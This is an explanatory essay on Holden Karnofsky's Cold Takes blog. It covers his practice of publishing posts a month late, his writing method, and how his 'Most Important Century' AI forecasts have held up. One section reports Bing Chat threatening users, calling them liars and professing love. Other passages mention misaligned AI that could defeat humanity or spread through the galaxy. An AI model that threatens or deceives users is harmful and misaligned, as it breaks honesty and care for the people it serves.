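# Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes and slow, durable writing about AI

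## What Cold Takes was and what it promised

Cold Takes is a blog by Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker and AI safety researcher. He started it in July 2021 and published 103 posts in the next two and a half years, on artificial intelligence, the very long-run future, the history of human well-being, ethics and occasionally basketball. Unusually, Karnofsky wrote most posts at least a month before he published them, and tried to publish only what was still worth reading by then. A cold take is a post of this kind, as opposed to commentary written in reaction to an event and published while it is still news.

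A cold take is meant to be durable writing, with a main argument that stays useful after people have forgotten the events around it. AI is an awkward subject for this because a lot can change in a month. Whether other AI writers should write this way anyway depends on how well Karnofsky's posts have held up and whether they reached the readers he wanted.

### Karnofsky before the blog

Karnofsky came to AI through his work on charity. In the mid-2000s he worked at Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, where he and a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld, started a club whose members pooled money and researched where to give it. In 2007 the two quit to do this full-time and founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a short list to donors. The charities it recommends typically prevent malaria or supplement diets in low-income countries, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a short profile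 by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit he used to advise.

His second organization, Open Philanthropy, grew out of a GiveWell project for more speculative giving. It took its own name in 2014 and has since become Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By August 2019 it had made about 650 grants worth $857 million. Since 2015 it has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Karnofsky also sat on the board of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. When he announced a blog that would mostly ignore the news, he had ready access to news about AI, since he was co-CEO of one of the field's biggest funders and had an insider's view of one of its leading companies.

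GiveWell and Open Philanthropy are both part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. In Cold Takes' *About* (2021), Karnofsky warned readers that he would be writing from the end of the movement he called "avant-garde effective altruism". If effective altruism were jazz, he suggested, giving to global health charities would be Louis Armstrong, because everyone respects it and most people start there. But people obsessed with jazz also come to like things that hardly sound like music to anyone else, and lifelong effective altruists likewise take up causes that few outsiders would associate with doing good, such as AI, the cause Karnofsky turned to first.

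### The first post

Karnofsky opened Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021) with "Welcome to Cold Takes, where it's always fine to read the post later!" The name plays on "hot take", a quick opinion about something in the news. He explained that most posts would be at least a month old when he published them, and some much older, and that he would try to post things that were worth posting anyway.

This promise was modest. It covered only "most" posts, and he made exceptions, including one whose title he marked "(rare hot take)". A month is long enough to outlast a news cycle or two, but a draft that still looks good after a month is only weak evidence of how it will look in five years, and he was the only judge. The delay could weed out posts that were interesting only because they were early, but to write posts that stayed useful for years, he also had to choose subjects that would last.

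The subjects he listed were slow-moving. He planned to write about futurism, by which he meant the next 10,000 years and beyond, and "quantitative macrohistory", or very long-run trends in things like quality of life and the pace of innovation. He would also cover how to decide what to believe when one has time to digest less than 1% of the relevant arguments, and the ethics of choosing a career or a charity. Finally, he would post links he felt like sharing, often quite old ones, which he later advertised as so old that "you can't believe I'm posting them now".

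He also announced five series. In the first and best known, "Most Important Century", he planned to argue in about ten pieces that the 21st century has a high probability of being the most important one for humanity because of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky thought such AI might arrive within a few decades and dramatically speed up science and technology. He thought this could lead to a radically different world, in particular through mind uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers.

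A second series would ask whether life has gotten better over history. A third, "Searching for Atlantis", would ask whether the world was doing something wrong in innovation compared with the past. Karnofsky distinguished this from the debate over whether innovation is slowing down, since a slowdown might be inevitable. The fourth would weigh, among other things, the pros and cons of writing down probabilities and values when making decisions. The fifth would set out the best case he knew for a hardcore utilitarian ethics, in which many small benefits can outweigh one huge harm, and lowering the risk of extinction may matter more than helping anyone now alive. He promised to cover the weaknesses of that case too.

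He kept to this plan fairly closely. The AI series ran from July to September 2021, and the history of well-being took up much of October and November. "Bayesian Mindset", on explicit probabilities, came out in December. The innovation series appeared in January 2022 under a better title, "Where's Today's Beethoven?", and posts on ethics followed in February. Karnofsky could plan most of a year ahead because his topics, unlike those of reactive commentary, didn't depend on events that hadn't happened yet.

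Karnofsky joked that he would keep a page of highlights linking to the pieces with the most "likes", but that only he had access to the "like" button. The highlights would therefore be the posts he liked best. On most platforms, readers' clicks help determine which pieces other readers see, and writers quickly learn what gets clicked. Karnofsky avoided that influence by choosing the highlights himself, but he also gave up a rough measure of which pieces readers liked.

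### Who it was for

Karnofsky wanted more readers, and he made that plain in the announcement he wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In his first post he gave up timeliness and made fun of popularity as a measure of quality, but he did not renounce readers. The delay and the missing "like" button can easily give the impression that he did not much care who read him, and people sometimes remember the blog that way.

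Karnofsky told the Forum that many posts were meant for people who were interested in the sort of topics effective altruists discuss but had no background in them. He said he would appreciate it if members shared the blog in ways likely to reach such people. He promised one long piece and a couple of shorter ones each week for at least the first few months. The blog would have no comments section, but he would copy the longer and more relevant pieces to the Forum and send readers there to discuss them. He would sometimes post companion pieces that required more familiarity with effective altruism only on the Forum, so that they wouldn't distract newcomers.

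He also tried to help readers by releasing the AI series in audio, PDF and Kindle versions as well as on the web. In March 2022 he ran a survey asking readers what they wanted more and less of. Although he wanted readers, he was less keen on publicity and mostly waited for invitations to discuss his work.

One Forum member doubted that the format suited the audience, pointing out that long articles feel like work to a lot of people and that short videos might reach newcomers more easily. The worry was fair, since the long pieces of the first summer took between 11 and 23 minutes to read, by the blog's own estimates, and some later ones took over half an hour. Another member replied that videos take extra people and a lot of work besides writing, and that existing channels would be better placed to make them. That was a reason to leave videos to others, but it left open how many people without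 a background in the subject would read a dozen long essays on the future of humanity.

Another exchange on the Forum matters more for whether slow writing should be a general norm. A reader asked, only half joking, whether commenters on the blog should also write their comments a month in advance and post them only if they still seemed worthwhile. Karnofsky said there was no need, because the coldness came from his own style and schedule and was "not a request for others". At the launch, at least, he was describing how he worked, not how people ought to write about AI, so anyone who wants to make the practice a norm has to argue for it themselves.

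### The observer who is billions of years old

The nearest he came to a rationale was a short post of August 5, 2021. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* (2021), was answering a reaction to an earlier essay, "This Can't Go On", about why today's rate of economic growth cannot last another 10,000 years. The reaction was roughly: fine, call me in a few thousand years. (He had published that essay only two days before, so either he had heard this from people who read drafts or the reply was not a very cold take.)

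Karnofsky answered that he tries to look at the world as an observer billions of years old would. To such an observer, modern economic growth that began several lifetimes ago has only just started, and a trend that might last another few thousand years is about to end. He admitted that he takes this view partly because he finds it refreshing, but he also had two arguments for it.

The first is moral. He thinks things matter more when they affect more people, and far more people will live over the coming billions of years than over the next generation or two. If all people matter equally, the long-run future matters more than the near future. He considered the objection that nobody can do anything that will affect all those people, so we should focus on the generations we can actually help, but he was "not convinced". His example was reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that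 would destroy humanity's future. People can work on that today, and the effects could last as long as there is anyone to feel them. Even if he could think of no such example, he wrote, he would still want to look for one, and he would still find it useful to step back from the news and ask whether any of it affects whether civilization ends up exploding in growth, stagnating or collapsing.

Karnofsky's second argument is that people are too quick to dismiss wild claims about the future. Nearly all scientific and economic progress has happened in a tiny fraction of the time humans have existed, but cars and skyscrapers look normal to us because we live in that period. He thinks people therefore assume that the way things have been for a few generations is stable and has some hidden wisdom in it. Someone who had watched all of human history would know how odd the present is, and might be better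 at noticing which strange possibilities could really happen.

The case rests mostly on the moral argument, which is weakest where it moves from "the far future matters enormously" to "we can affect it". Looking for ways to affect it is reasonable, but that doesn't show that any exist. The argument from surprise assumes less, because even someone who cares only about the next fifty years could use a reminder that the last two hundred were not typical.

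Both arguments support choosing subjects by how long they will matter, but neither quite supports waiting a month to publish. The two practices can even conflict. Karnofsky judged news by whether it matters in the grand scheme of things, and although most news doesn't, news about AI is the kind most likely to. If he is right that this may be the most important century of all time, and that AI is the reason, then some of this year's AI news may be exactly what an observer billions of years old would want to hear about, and a writer with something useful to add may do more good by publishing it this week.

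### From three posts a week to none

At first Karnofsky kept the pace he had promised. The Cold Takes index lists 34 posts between July 13 and the end of September 2021, almost exactly three a week, and 64 by the end of the year. He published a substantial piece every Tuesday. Although he wrote slowly, his stock of finished drafts meant he could publish more regularly than most people who write in response to the news.

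But on March 9, 2022, Karnofsky told readers in *Programming note* (2022) that he had gone through a lot of his backlog and would post less often, because he wanted to work on some thorny questions about how to make the best of the most important century. He had published 19 posts in the first ten weeks of that year, and he published only 12 in the rest of it. His subject matter also narrowed, and from the end of November 2022 onward, every post was about AI or about what people could do to help with the most important century.

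Seven more posts followed in January and February 2023. In late February Karnofsky announced a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety directly, and within a week the regular posts had stopped. As of August 2026, the newest post in the index was *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2024), published on January 18, 2024. In it he acknowledged that it was his first post in almost a year and that the blog was no longer a priority, though he still expected to post occasionally. The current *About (+highlights)* page says he no longer expects "many or any new pieces" but thinks a lot of the old ones are worth reading. That claim is the one to check, because the name Cold Takes implies writing that lasts.

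The same page still lists Karnofsky as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank he joined in 2024, but this is out of date. He moved in January 2025 to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*, reported the hire that February, with confirmation from a company spokesperson. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, dates his move to January 2025. He has worked mainly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. He led the development of the third version, released on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research group GovAI, also credit him with leading it.

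Karnofsky had ties to Anthropic before he worked there. He married Daniela Amodei in 2017, and she co-founded the company after leaving OpenAI in late 2020, some months before Cold Takes began. METR discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Readers who come to his arguments about AI years later, with only the blog's own pages to go by, should know this, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

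## How the posts were written, and when speed won

Working out what to say took Karnofsky much longer than the month a draft sat waiting, and was probably harder. *Learning By Writing* (2022) explains how he did it, for people who wondered how he came to have detailed opinions on so many topics. He writes down a view long before he is qualified to have one, tries to refute it, and uses the flaws he finds to decide what to read next. Many people instead read about a new subject until they feel qualified to have a view, then write it up.

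### From one wrong view to its opposite

Karnofsky starts by picking a claim that might be true and would be important if it were. His example was that human life has gotten gradually and consistently better throughout history. He then reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side and talks to a few people who know more than he does. For this claim, he read parts of two books by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and looked for critics who denied that life had improved. He mostly found claims about how peaceful hunter-gatherers were.

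At this point he writes down what he calls an "incredibly premature hypothesis" and defends it as aggressively as he can. His first draft held that life had improved throughout history, and that there was no evidence that hunter-gatherers had better lives. They were very violent, he argued, so the earliest times probably fit the same upward trend. He also cited apes, whose lives seemed horrible, but later dropped that argument because he never resolved some claims about peaceful bonobos.

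Next he criticizes the draft. All his charts came from books that might be biased, and he had only skimmed the critics. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, the rest of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia seemed to suggest.

Karnofsky thinks it helps to write before reading much because big questions break up into too many small ones for anyone to master both sides of each. "Has life gotten better?" becomes many questions, each about whether one measure of well-being improved over one period. Once he had written down that a huge number of charts show improvement over the last few centuries, he could see that studying any one of them closely would hardly change his mind. His case was weakest on hunter-gatherers, so he read about them. At this stage he rarely reads anything from start to finish, and instead skips around for whatever is most likely to change his conclusion.

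Then he revises the claim or switches sides. Sometimes he argues the opposite case before he believes it, because he gets further by noticing how the best argument for each side strikes him than by trying to be even-handed from the start. Here he reversed his position. In his new draft, he argued that hunter-gatherers had gotten some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, that agriculture had ruined this, and that humanity had been recovering ever since. He called for far more research into how these societies lived, as a better bet than just pushing ahead with science and technology.

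He tried to build the best case he could for this view, but it didn't hold up either. After several more rounds, he published a run of posts in October and November 2021. In one, he argued that gender relations before agriculture were far from Wikipedia's rosy picture, though the evidence was inconclusive and the comparison with today especially unclear. In another, he argued that hunter-gatherers were very violent, but that violence probably got even worse after the development of agriculture and fell only later, at some unknown point. If that is right, life did not improve steadily, but it did not decline from a peaceful past either. He wrote of his original hypothesis and its opposite, "I now think both are wrong."

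He asks other people to tear his view apart only when he can no longer easily do it himself. He starts with acquaintances who are likely to be helpful, then moves on to experts and the public.

### What the time buys

If Karnofsky had posted his first draft, he would have told readers that nothing supported the case for hunter-gatherers, then told them nearly the opposite, then retracted that too. Some writers could cheerfully reverse themselves in public, but others would find reasons to keep defending what they published first. Karnofsky counts the temptation to stick with his earlier view among the hard parts of the process, even when he hasn't published anything.

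But this benefit comes from the rounds of attack, not from the month the draft sits unpublished. The month does give the author useful time to show the draft around, and a chance to notice that nobody, including the author, cares about the subject anymore. Still, a writer in a hurry who went through all of Karnofsky's steps and published the same afternoon would have made the same reversals.

Waiting too long to publish also has a drawback, because each extra week in private delays criticism from outside readers. Karnofsky stops when he can't easily find more problems, so the quality of the result depends on how good he is at finding them. One reader, who described themselves as extremely open to new ideas, worried about flipping back and forth almost forever. Karnofsky says that when he publishes, he is thinking less "this is great and definitely right" than that it's time to see whether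 others can find problems.

Karnofsky describes the process as exhausting, "a bit of a mental health gauntlet". He keeps feeling that he knows what he thinks, then starts writing and finds that he doesn't. Every subquestion could take a lifetime, and after researching something in great depth he often realizes that most of the work wasn't necessary. He can hardly predict when a project will be done. Half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or conventional wisdom, and whoever he tells says they had already assumed as much.

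I'd be less bothered by the last of these than he is.

A reader could fairly say that a conclusion someone has tried hard to overturn deserves more trust than the same conclusion taken for granted. The unpredictable finishing dates are a bigger problem for writing about AI, because a writer who can't tell whether a piece will take two weeks or four months can't promise to have it ready before a vote or a product launch.

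The method also seems easier to admire than to use. On LessWrong, a discussion site where Karnofsky also posted the piece, the moderators highlighted it, and one reader called his posts on research and writing the most useful on the blog. Another regretted not having tried the technique after vaguely intending to for two years.

### Answering tweets by fax

Karnofsky also tried debating with a delay. In *Cold Links: misc* (December 2021), he quoted November tweets about his posts and linked to his replies, which he put on his own site because he doesn't tweet. The replies came two to seven weeks after the tweets, a delay he compared to insulting someone in person and getting their comeback by fax six years later.

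The people he answered included the journalist Ezra Klein, who had commented on a post that used a ship as a metaphor for different worldviews, and Will Buckner, who had criticized the post on gender relations before agriculture. Karnofsky had used the full method for the post on gender relations, and it still drew public criticism that he thought worth answering.

The lag suits later readers, who can find the criticism and the answer together. It is much worse for persuading the people who saw the original tweets, most of whom had probably moved on by mid-December. Waiting works better for checking a claim than for arguing about one. On the same page, Karnofsky looked up the study behind a Daily Mail headline saying that couples who meet online are six times more likely to divorce within three years. He found that divorce rates after ten years were similar, and that the online couples' divorces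 just tended to come earlier. Anyone who reacted to the headline alone would have got the wrong idea. He also had doubts about the study's rigor.

### Two pandemic posts

The first clear exception to the delay came on August 12, 2021, a month after the blog opened, when the Delta variant of COVID-19 was spreading. *A few quick links re: COVID-19/Delta* (2021) collected sources on how risky the virus was at the time. One of them estimated that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines cut the risk of infection by 83% against Delta, compared with 90% before. Karnofsky also gave what he called a very hacky way for people taking average precautions to estimate their daily chance of infection, by dividing the number of new cases per 100,000 people in their area by 100,000. He also linked to shops that had rapid tests.

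Most of this would have been useless a month later. Waiting to publish filters out trivia, but it also filters out information that people need now and won't need later. Writing quickly was fairly low-risk here because Karnofsky was mainly passing on other people's careful work.

Karnofsky took a bigger risk on December 6, 2021, just after the Omicron variant appeared, with a post he labeled a "rare hot take". In *Candidate for "highest-stakes question of the next several months"* (2021), he asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve Omicron-specific boosters the way it approves each year's flu shots, without new studies, or delay them with more requirements. He urged any reader who could help bring about the faster option to drop everything else and do so. He called the post a "snap take" and said he didn't have time to write it up thoroughly and still put it out quickly.

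Within about two weeks, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who then wrote a great deal about COVID-19 and now writes long weekly roundups on AI, had emailed to say that boosters were the wrong thing to push for. He thought they would come too late for the coming wave even if approved immediately, and that it would be better to speed up the approval and production of Paxlovid, an antiviral drug. In *Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (December 22, 2021), Karnofsky wrote that he no longer saw any chance of the boosters being approved soon, given new evidence on how well ordinary boosters worked and comments from officials. He still thought the agency should have approved them already.

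His usual method might well have caught the problem. He had admitted that he hadn't worked out how much delay manufacturing would cause, and a forecaster he quoted in support had predicted that, even under optimistic scenarios, the new boosters would arrive only after the first Omicron wave hit. In a slower piece, that prediction would have been an obvious thing to research next. But a month's delay would have brought the post out in January, when he had given up on quick approval, so following the rule would have prevented the mistake only by stopping him from publishing in time. With stakes that high, a small chance of influencing the decision could justify an underresearched post, though nothing suggests that this one had any influence.

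The argument with Mowshowitz also produced a bet. Mowshowitz put a 70% chance on Omicron sweeping through the country by March 2022 and more or less ending the pandemic, and Karnofsky put it at 50%. They agreed that Karnofsky would pay $40 if at least 75% of US cases between January 2022 and February 2023 came in the first two months, and that otherwise Mowshowitz would pay $60. By his own estimate, each would come out $10 ahead on average. Karnofsky said it was in many ways "a completely insane bet" for him to make, since Mowshowitz had studied the subject far more. Karnofsky's main argument was that people had predicted a huge final wave several times before and it hadn't happened.

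Karnofsky won, according to *Will Holden win his Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. He would also have won if an enormous winter wave had been followed by enough later cases, so the result counts more against the idea of a final wave than against Mowshowitz's warning about the winter. Karnofsky had said in advance that neither of them should gain much credibility from one bet. Still, a hurried email exchange had produced a precise prediction that anyone could check.

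### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft released a test version of its chatbot Bing Chat, which threatened users, called them liars and told one that it was in love with him. Karnofsky gave his view on February 28, while the story was still news, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023). He had no access to the chatbot and relied on tweets and articles, especially a list of examples from Mowshowitz.

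Karnofsky's best guess was that Bing Chat was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that it had perhaps had less of the training that makes other chatbots polite. He didn't think it posed any risk of global catastrophe, but he worried that nobody had clearly explained its behavior. Companies were racing to build bigger "digital brains" with very little idea of what was going on inside them. He guessed that if they kept going, the results would eventually be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity. He expected Microsoft to make the chatbot less weird, and warned that this might falsely reassure people.

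Only the opening of this post depends on the news. The rest is an argument he had been making in much longer posts over the previous three months, which is probably why he could write the post quickly and have it still make sense to someone who has forgotten Bing Chat.

He also needed a faster writer. Mowshowitz had already compiled the list, and if everyone had waited a month, there would have been none to recommend. Mowshowitz once put a note on his Bing roundup saying that he was editing it in real time in response to late feedback, and that the changes so far were minor. This is a good way to fix a wrong detail, but it would be a poor way to handle a reversal like the one on hunter-gatherers, where the whole argument had to go and people who had read the first version might never come back to read the next.

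### The day-one post and the five-week analysis

Karnofsky's most prominent response to an event came after Cold Takes had gone quiet. He published his long post on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, on the day the company released it. Williams and Freund explain that under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 drops that unilateral commitment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

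Karnofsky published the post quickly, but after long thought. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and much of the post answered questions from people who had seen the new policy in advance. The post came too late to shape the decision, which he had spent a year influencing in private, but he could still affect how people understood it. Critics replied under the post, and he argued back in the same thread. Had he waited a month, others would have explained his reasons for him. Few writers get a year's notice of the news, though, and he had it because he had helped write the policy he was defending.

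Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually writes much faster, took five weeks to write about version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, longer than Cold Takes' standard of a month. In the week of the release he told readers that he was behind and listed the policy among the posts he still owed them. On April 1, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. Two days later he assessed the new policy as a document in its own right.

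Waiting plainly gave Mowshowitz material he couldn't have quoted on the first day. Much of his first post consists of what other people, including Anthropic employees, had said since the release. One employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that many staff, himself included, had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. Mowshowitz also protected readers against his own mistakes by promising to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

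His backlog shows that when a writer tries to keep up with everything, the big subjects can wait behind the small ones. Under that week's roundup, a reader told Mowshowitz that his responses to individual AI models within a week of their release were the least valuable part of an extremely valuable blog, and that he could write fewer of them and relax. That is one reader's taste, but it fits the Bing Chat case. Quick writing is most useful when someone has to act on it or when slower writers can build on it, and few people need an opinion of a new model in the week it comes out.

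### A post a day

Publishing quickly can also train writers. Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers in Berkeley, California, requires participants to publish every day or leave. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who coached at the first session in November 2025, says in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* that the minimum is 500 words and the purpose is to destroy procrastination and train people to write regularly. A resident who lasts the month publishes about 30 posts and can find out what readers think of each one. Karnofsky took around ten weeks to publish that many at his fastest.

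Gwern thinks that many talented people leave nothing behind because they don't finish things. A project has several stages, and failing at any one of them leaves nothing to show, so small differences in reliability multiply. Over the five stages Gwern lists, from having the idea to getting it into a journal, a scientist with a 60% chance of getting through each stage would publish about two and a half times as much as one with a 50% chance. Gwern suggests that the two might end up with ten papers and one, but a gap that large would take about 13 stages. The difference over five stages is still large, and a daily deadline is a direct way to practice the last one. Karnofsky's method has no predictable end, so a beginner who uses it could easily never finish anything.

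It is less clear that the daily pace produces posts worth keeping. Scott Alexander, an adviser at the second session in April 2026, said he was too old to manage it. In *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he complained that bloggers mostly get their opinions from other blogs, and urged residents to bring in facts from the world, or at least from people who had gone and looked. For some of the posts he is proudest of, he took a topic that everyone was already arguing about and worked hard to find out which side was right. That is close to what Karnofsky did with hunter-gatherers, and it is hard to finish such work by a midnight deadline.

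Gwern's own best-known idea took about nine years to form. From around 2011, Gwern kept noticing that progress in AI seemed to come more from computing power than from clever algorithms, but didn't have a thesis that tied the observations together. Then in 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. The idea "snapped in place", and Gwern wrote it down.

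## How well the "Most Important Century" series has lasted

Karnofsky's best-known idea also took years to form. He long doubted that anyone could be living in the most important century of all time, because the claim sounded suspiciously grand. But by 2021, Open Philanthropy was making large decisions about money and talent on the premise that it might be true. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said the reasoning behind those decisions consisted of informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and Google Docs that no skeptic could examine. His staff had spent about two years writing up the main parts as technical reports. He admired the reports, but they were too dense for most laypeople and no single text joined them together, which he said was "driving me crazy".

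On the Cold Takes summary page *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky makes "few-to-no claims to originality" and credits most of the content to Open Philanthropy's researchers and years of discussion with others. How well the series lasts therefore depends partly on how well that research lasts.

### From the present to the galaxy

Karnofsky begins *The Most Important Century*, the book form of his Cold Takes series, by arguing that humanity or its digital descendants will probably be able to spread through the galaxy one day, and that no other life seems to have done so yet. If so, we live in the tiny fraction of the galaxy's history in which it goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. This holds even if the expansion is 100,000 years away, because that delay would take up less than a pixel on a chart covering billions of years. He finds it just as strange to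 think that the expansion will never happen.

To show that this century is special, and not only this era, Karnofsky needs a reason why the distant future could arrive soon. He finds one in how economies grew for most of history. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. In his illustration, eight people have one idea each, and every idea raises the food supply by half. Food for eight becomes food for 205, and the next round starts with 205 people who again have one idea each. A couple of hundred years ago, population growth began to level off, and extra resources started making people richer instead of more numerous.

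AI could restore this feedback loop. Karnofsky calls the kind of AI that would do so PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Anyone with enough computers could copy such systems, so more resources would once again mean more minds and more ideas. Standard growth models imply that fully automating innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. In practice, growth would accelerate until it hit physical limits. Karnofsky said on the podcast that 100,000 years of progress might then take ten years, or one.

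The last step is about permanence. With enough technology, people might become software that others could copy, speed up or reset. Whoever ran the expansion into space could then choose the rulers and values of the new settlements, and have the environment correct itself whenever a society drifted from them. Karnofsky thinks such a lock-in could last billions of years. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose own goals are incompatible with human existence, could spread through the galaxy in our place. He thought it very unclear whether the outcome would be good or bad, and ended with a "call to vigilance" because he didn't want readers to rush into doing something and then move on.

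### 8,200 years of 2% growth

The claim that has aged best is that the world economy can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely, which simple arithmetic supports. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that it grows at 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States, and so doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8,200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and he assumes that nobody could get beyond it in that time, since that would take travel far faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy.

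The conclusion hardly depends on the exact inputs. If the galaxy had a million times as many atoms, growth could continue only about 700 years longer. At 1% a year, the economy would reach the same size in a little over 16,000 years, which is still very soon on Karnofsky's timeline. Nothing that has happened in AI since 2021 affects this argument.

Some readers objected that an economy measures value, not matter, so creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more materials. Karnofsky responded in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. His original post had already conceded that several world economies per atom was imaginable, but only if life changed more radically than it ever has. Strictly, then, he showed that either this kind of growth ends or the world becomes unrecognizable. A commenter on the Forum copy of *This Can't Go On* pointed to their own paper,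 which gives more fundamental reasons why growth must be limited. Karnofsky also cited a calculation about energy, a limit that is harder to get around with creativity. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

None of this shows anything about AI. Growth could end in stagnation, in an explosion that soon reaches the limits, or in collapse, and the calculation doesn't make any of these more likely. It also allows growth to continue at today's rate for another 5,000 years. Taken at face value, it makes this one of about 80 centuries in which the economy could grow this fast, which is unusual but far from enough to make it the most important century of all time. To argue that an explosion was likely, Karnofsky relied on a curve that his colleague David Roodman had fitted to economic history, which implies infinite growth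 this century. He noted that researchers still disagree about whether the curve has the right shape.

### The price of a brain-sized model

The dates were always going to go out of date sooner than the rest of the series. In the Cold Takes post *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He based these numbers mainly on biological anchors, a method from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

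Cotra asked how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that humans do, and when someone could afford it. Training means letting a model attempt a task a huge number of times and adjusting it after each attempt. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the cost depends on the size of the model, because a bigger model needs more computation for every attempt, and on the length of the task, because a longer task makes every attempt longer. Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of the human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than real ones. The largest models of 2021 were less than 1% of the brain's size.

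Technical reviewers argued most about the length of the tasks. A scientific paper takes a person months to write, and training a model on a million attempts of that length would be prohibitively expensive. But a model that has learned to write a good next sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that short task, without needing to be trained on essays. The cost of automating science depends heavily on how much of science can be broken into short tasks.

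Training the model on tasks that take days to months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much more AI companies would be able to spend, up to $1 trillion and beyond. In her forecast, transformative AI becomes likely around the time companies can afford this training. She used several guesses about the computation needed, including one as large as all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. Overall, she put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

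Karnofsky's own numbers are slightly more cautious than hers, even though he suspected that her dates were too late. He thought someone might find a much cheaper route than brute-force training, and that she had overestimated how hard the tasks were. He leaned later because of an "intuitive preference" for erring on the conservative side. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, written that November for skeptics, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method and still found it useful.

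### What went wrong with the dates

Scott Alexander revisited the method in early 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought Cotra had been impressively right that progress would come from computing power, and close on how much companies would spend on it. Her mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one paper on image recognition, a relatively easy task on which much of the progress had already happened. She had told readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

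Counting both hardware and algorithms, the effective computing power available for training a model grew about 10.7-fold a year. Forecasts like Cotra's were based on 3.6-fold growth. If transformative AI required a trillion times more effective computing power than AI had in 2020, reaching it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the corrected figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

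Alexander's verdict may be too kind. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander had found that the odder anchors did little harm, because the model's dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. But nobody can check the estimate of the computation needed until someone builds the AI, so 2030 is a better-informed forecast that events have not yet confirmed.

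Karnofsky's habit of reading up on whatever might overturn his conclusion could have led him to look into algorithmic progress. Instead he repeated a number that its author had flagged as weak, and moved the dates slightly in the wrong direction. Waiting another month to publish would have made no difference.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Nobody has built PASTA, but AI now does a good deal of the work in AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a second OpenAI report, published on November 18, estimated that in October the company's agents completed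 without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

In 2021 Karnofsky compared GPT-3 to a person who thinks for no more than a second about each word. Five years later, AI systems could finish a third of half-day and full-day research tasks, which is much faster progress than most readers would have guessed from "about 50% by 2060".

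But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the company says humans are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that would cover only one field, while PASTA would cover nearly all of science and technology. Both PASTA and the explosion in economic growth that Karnofsky expected to follow it remain forecasts.

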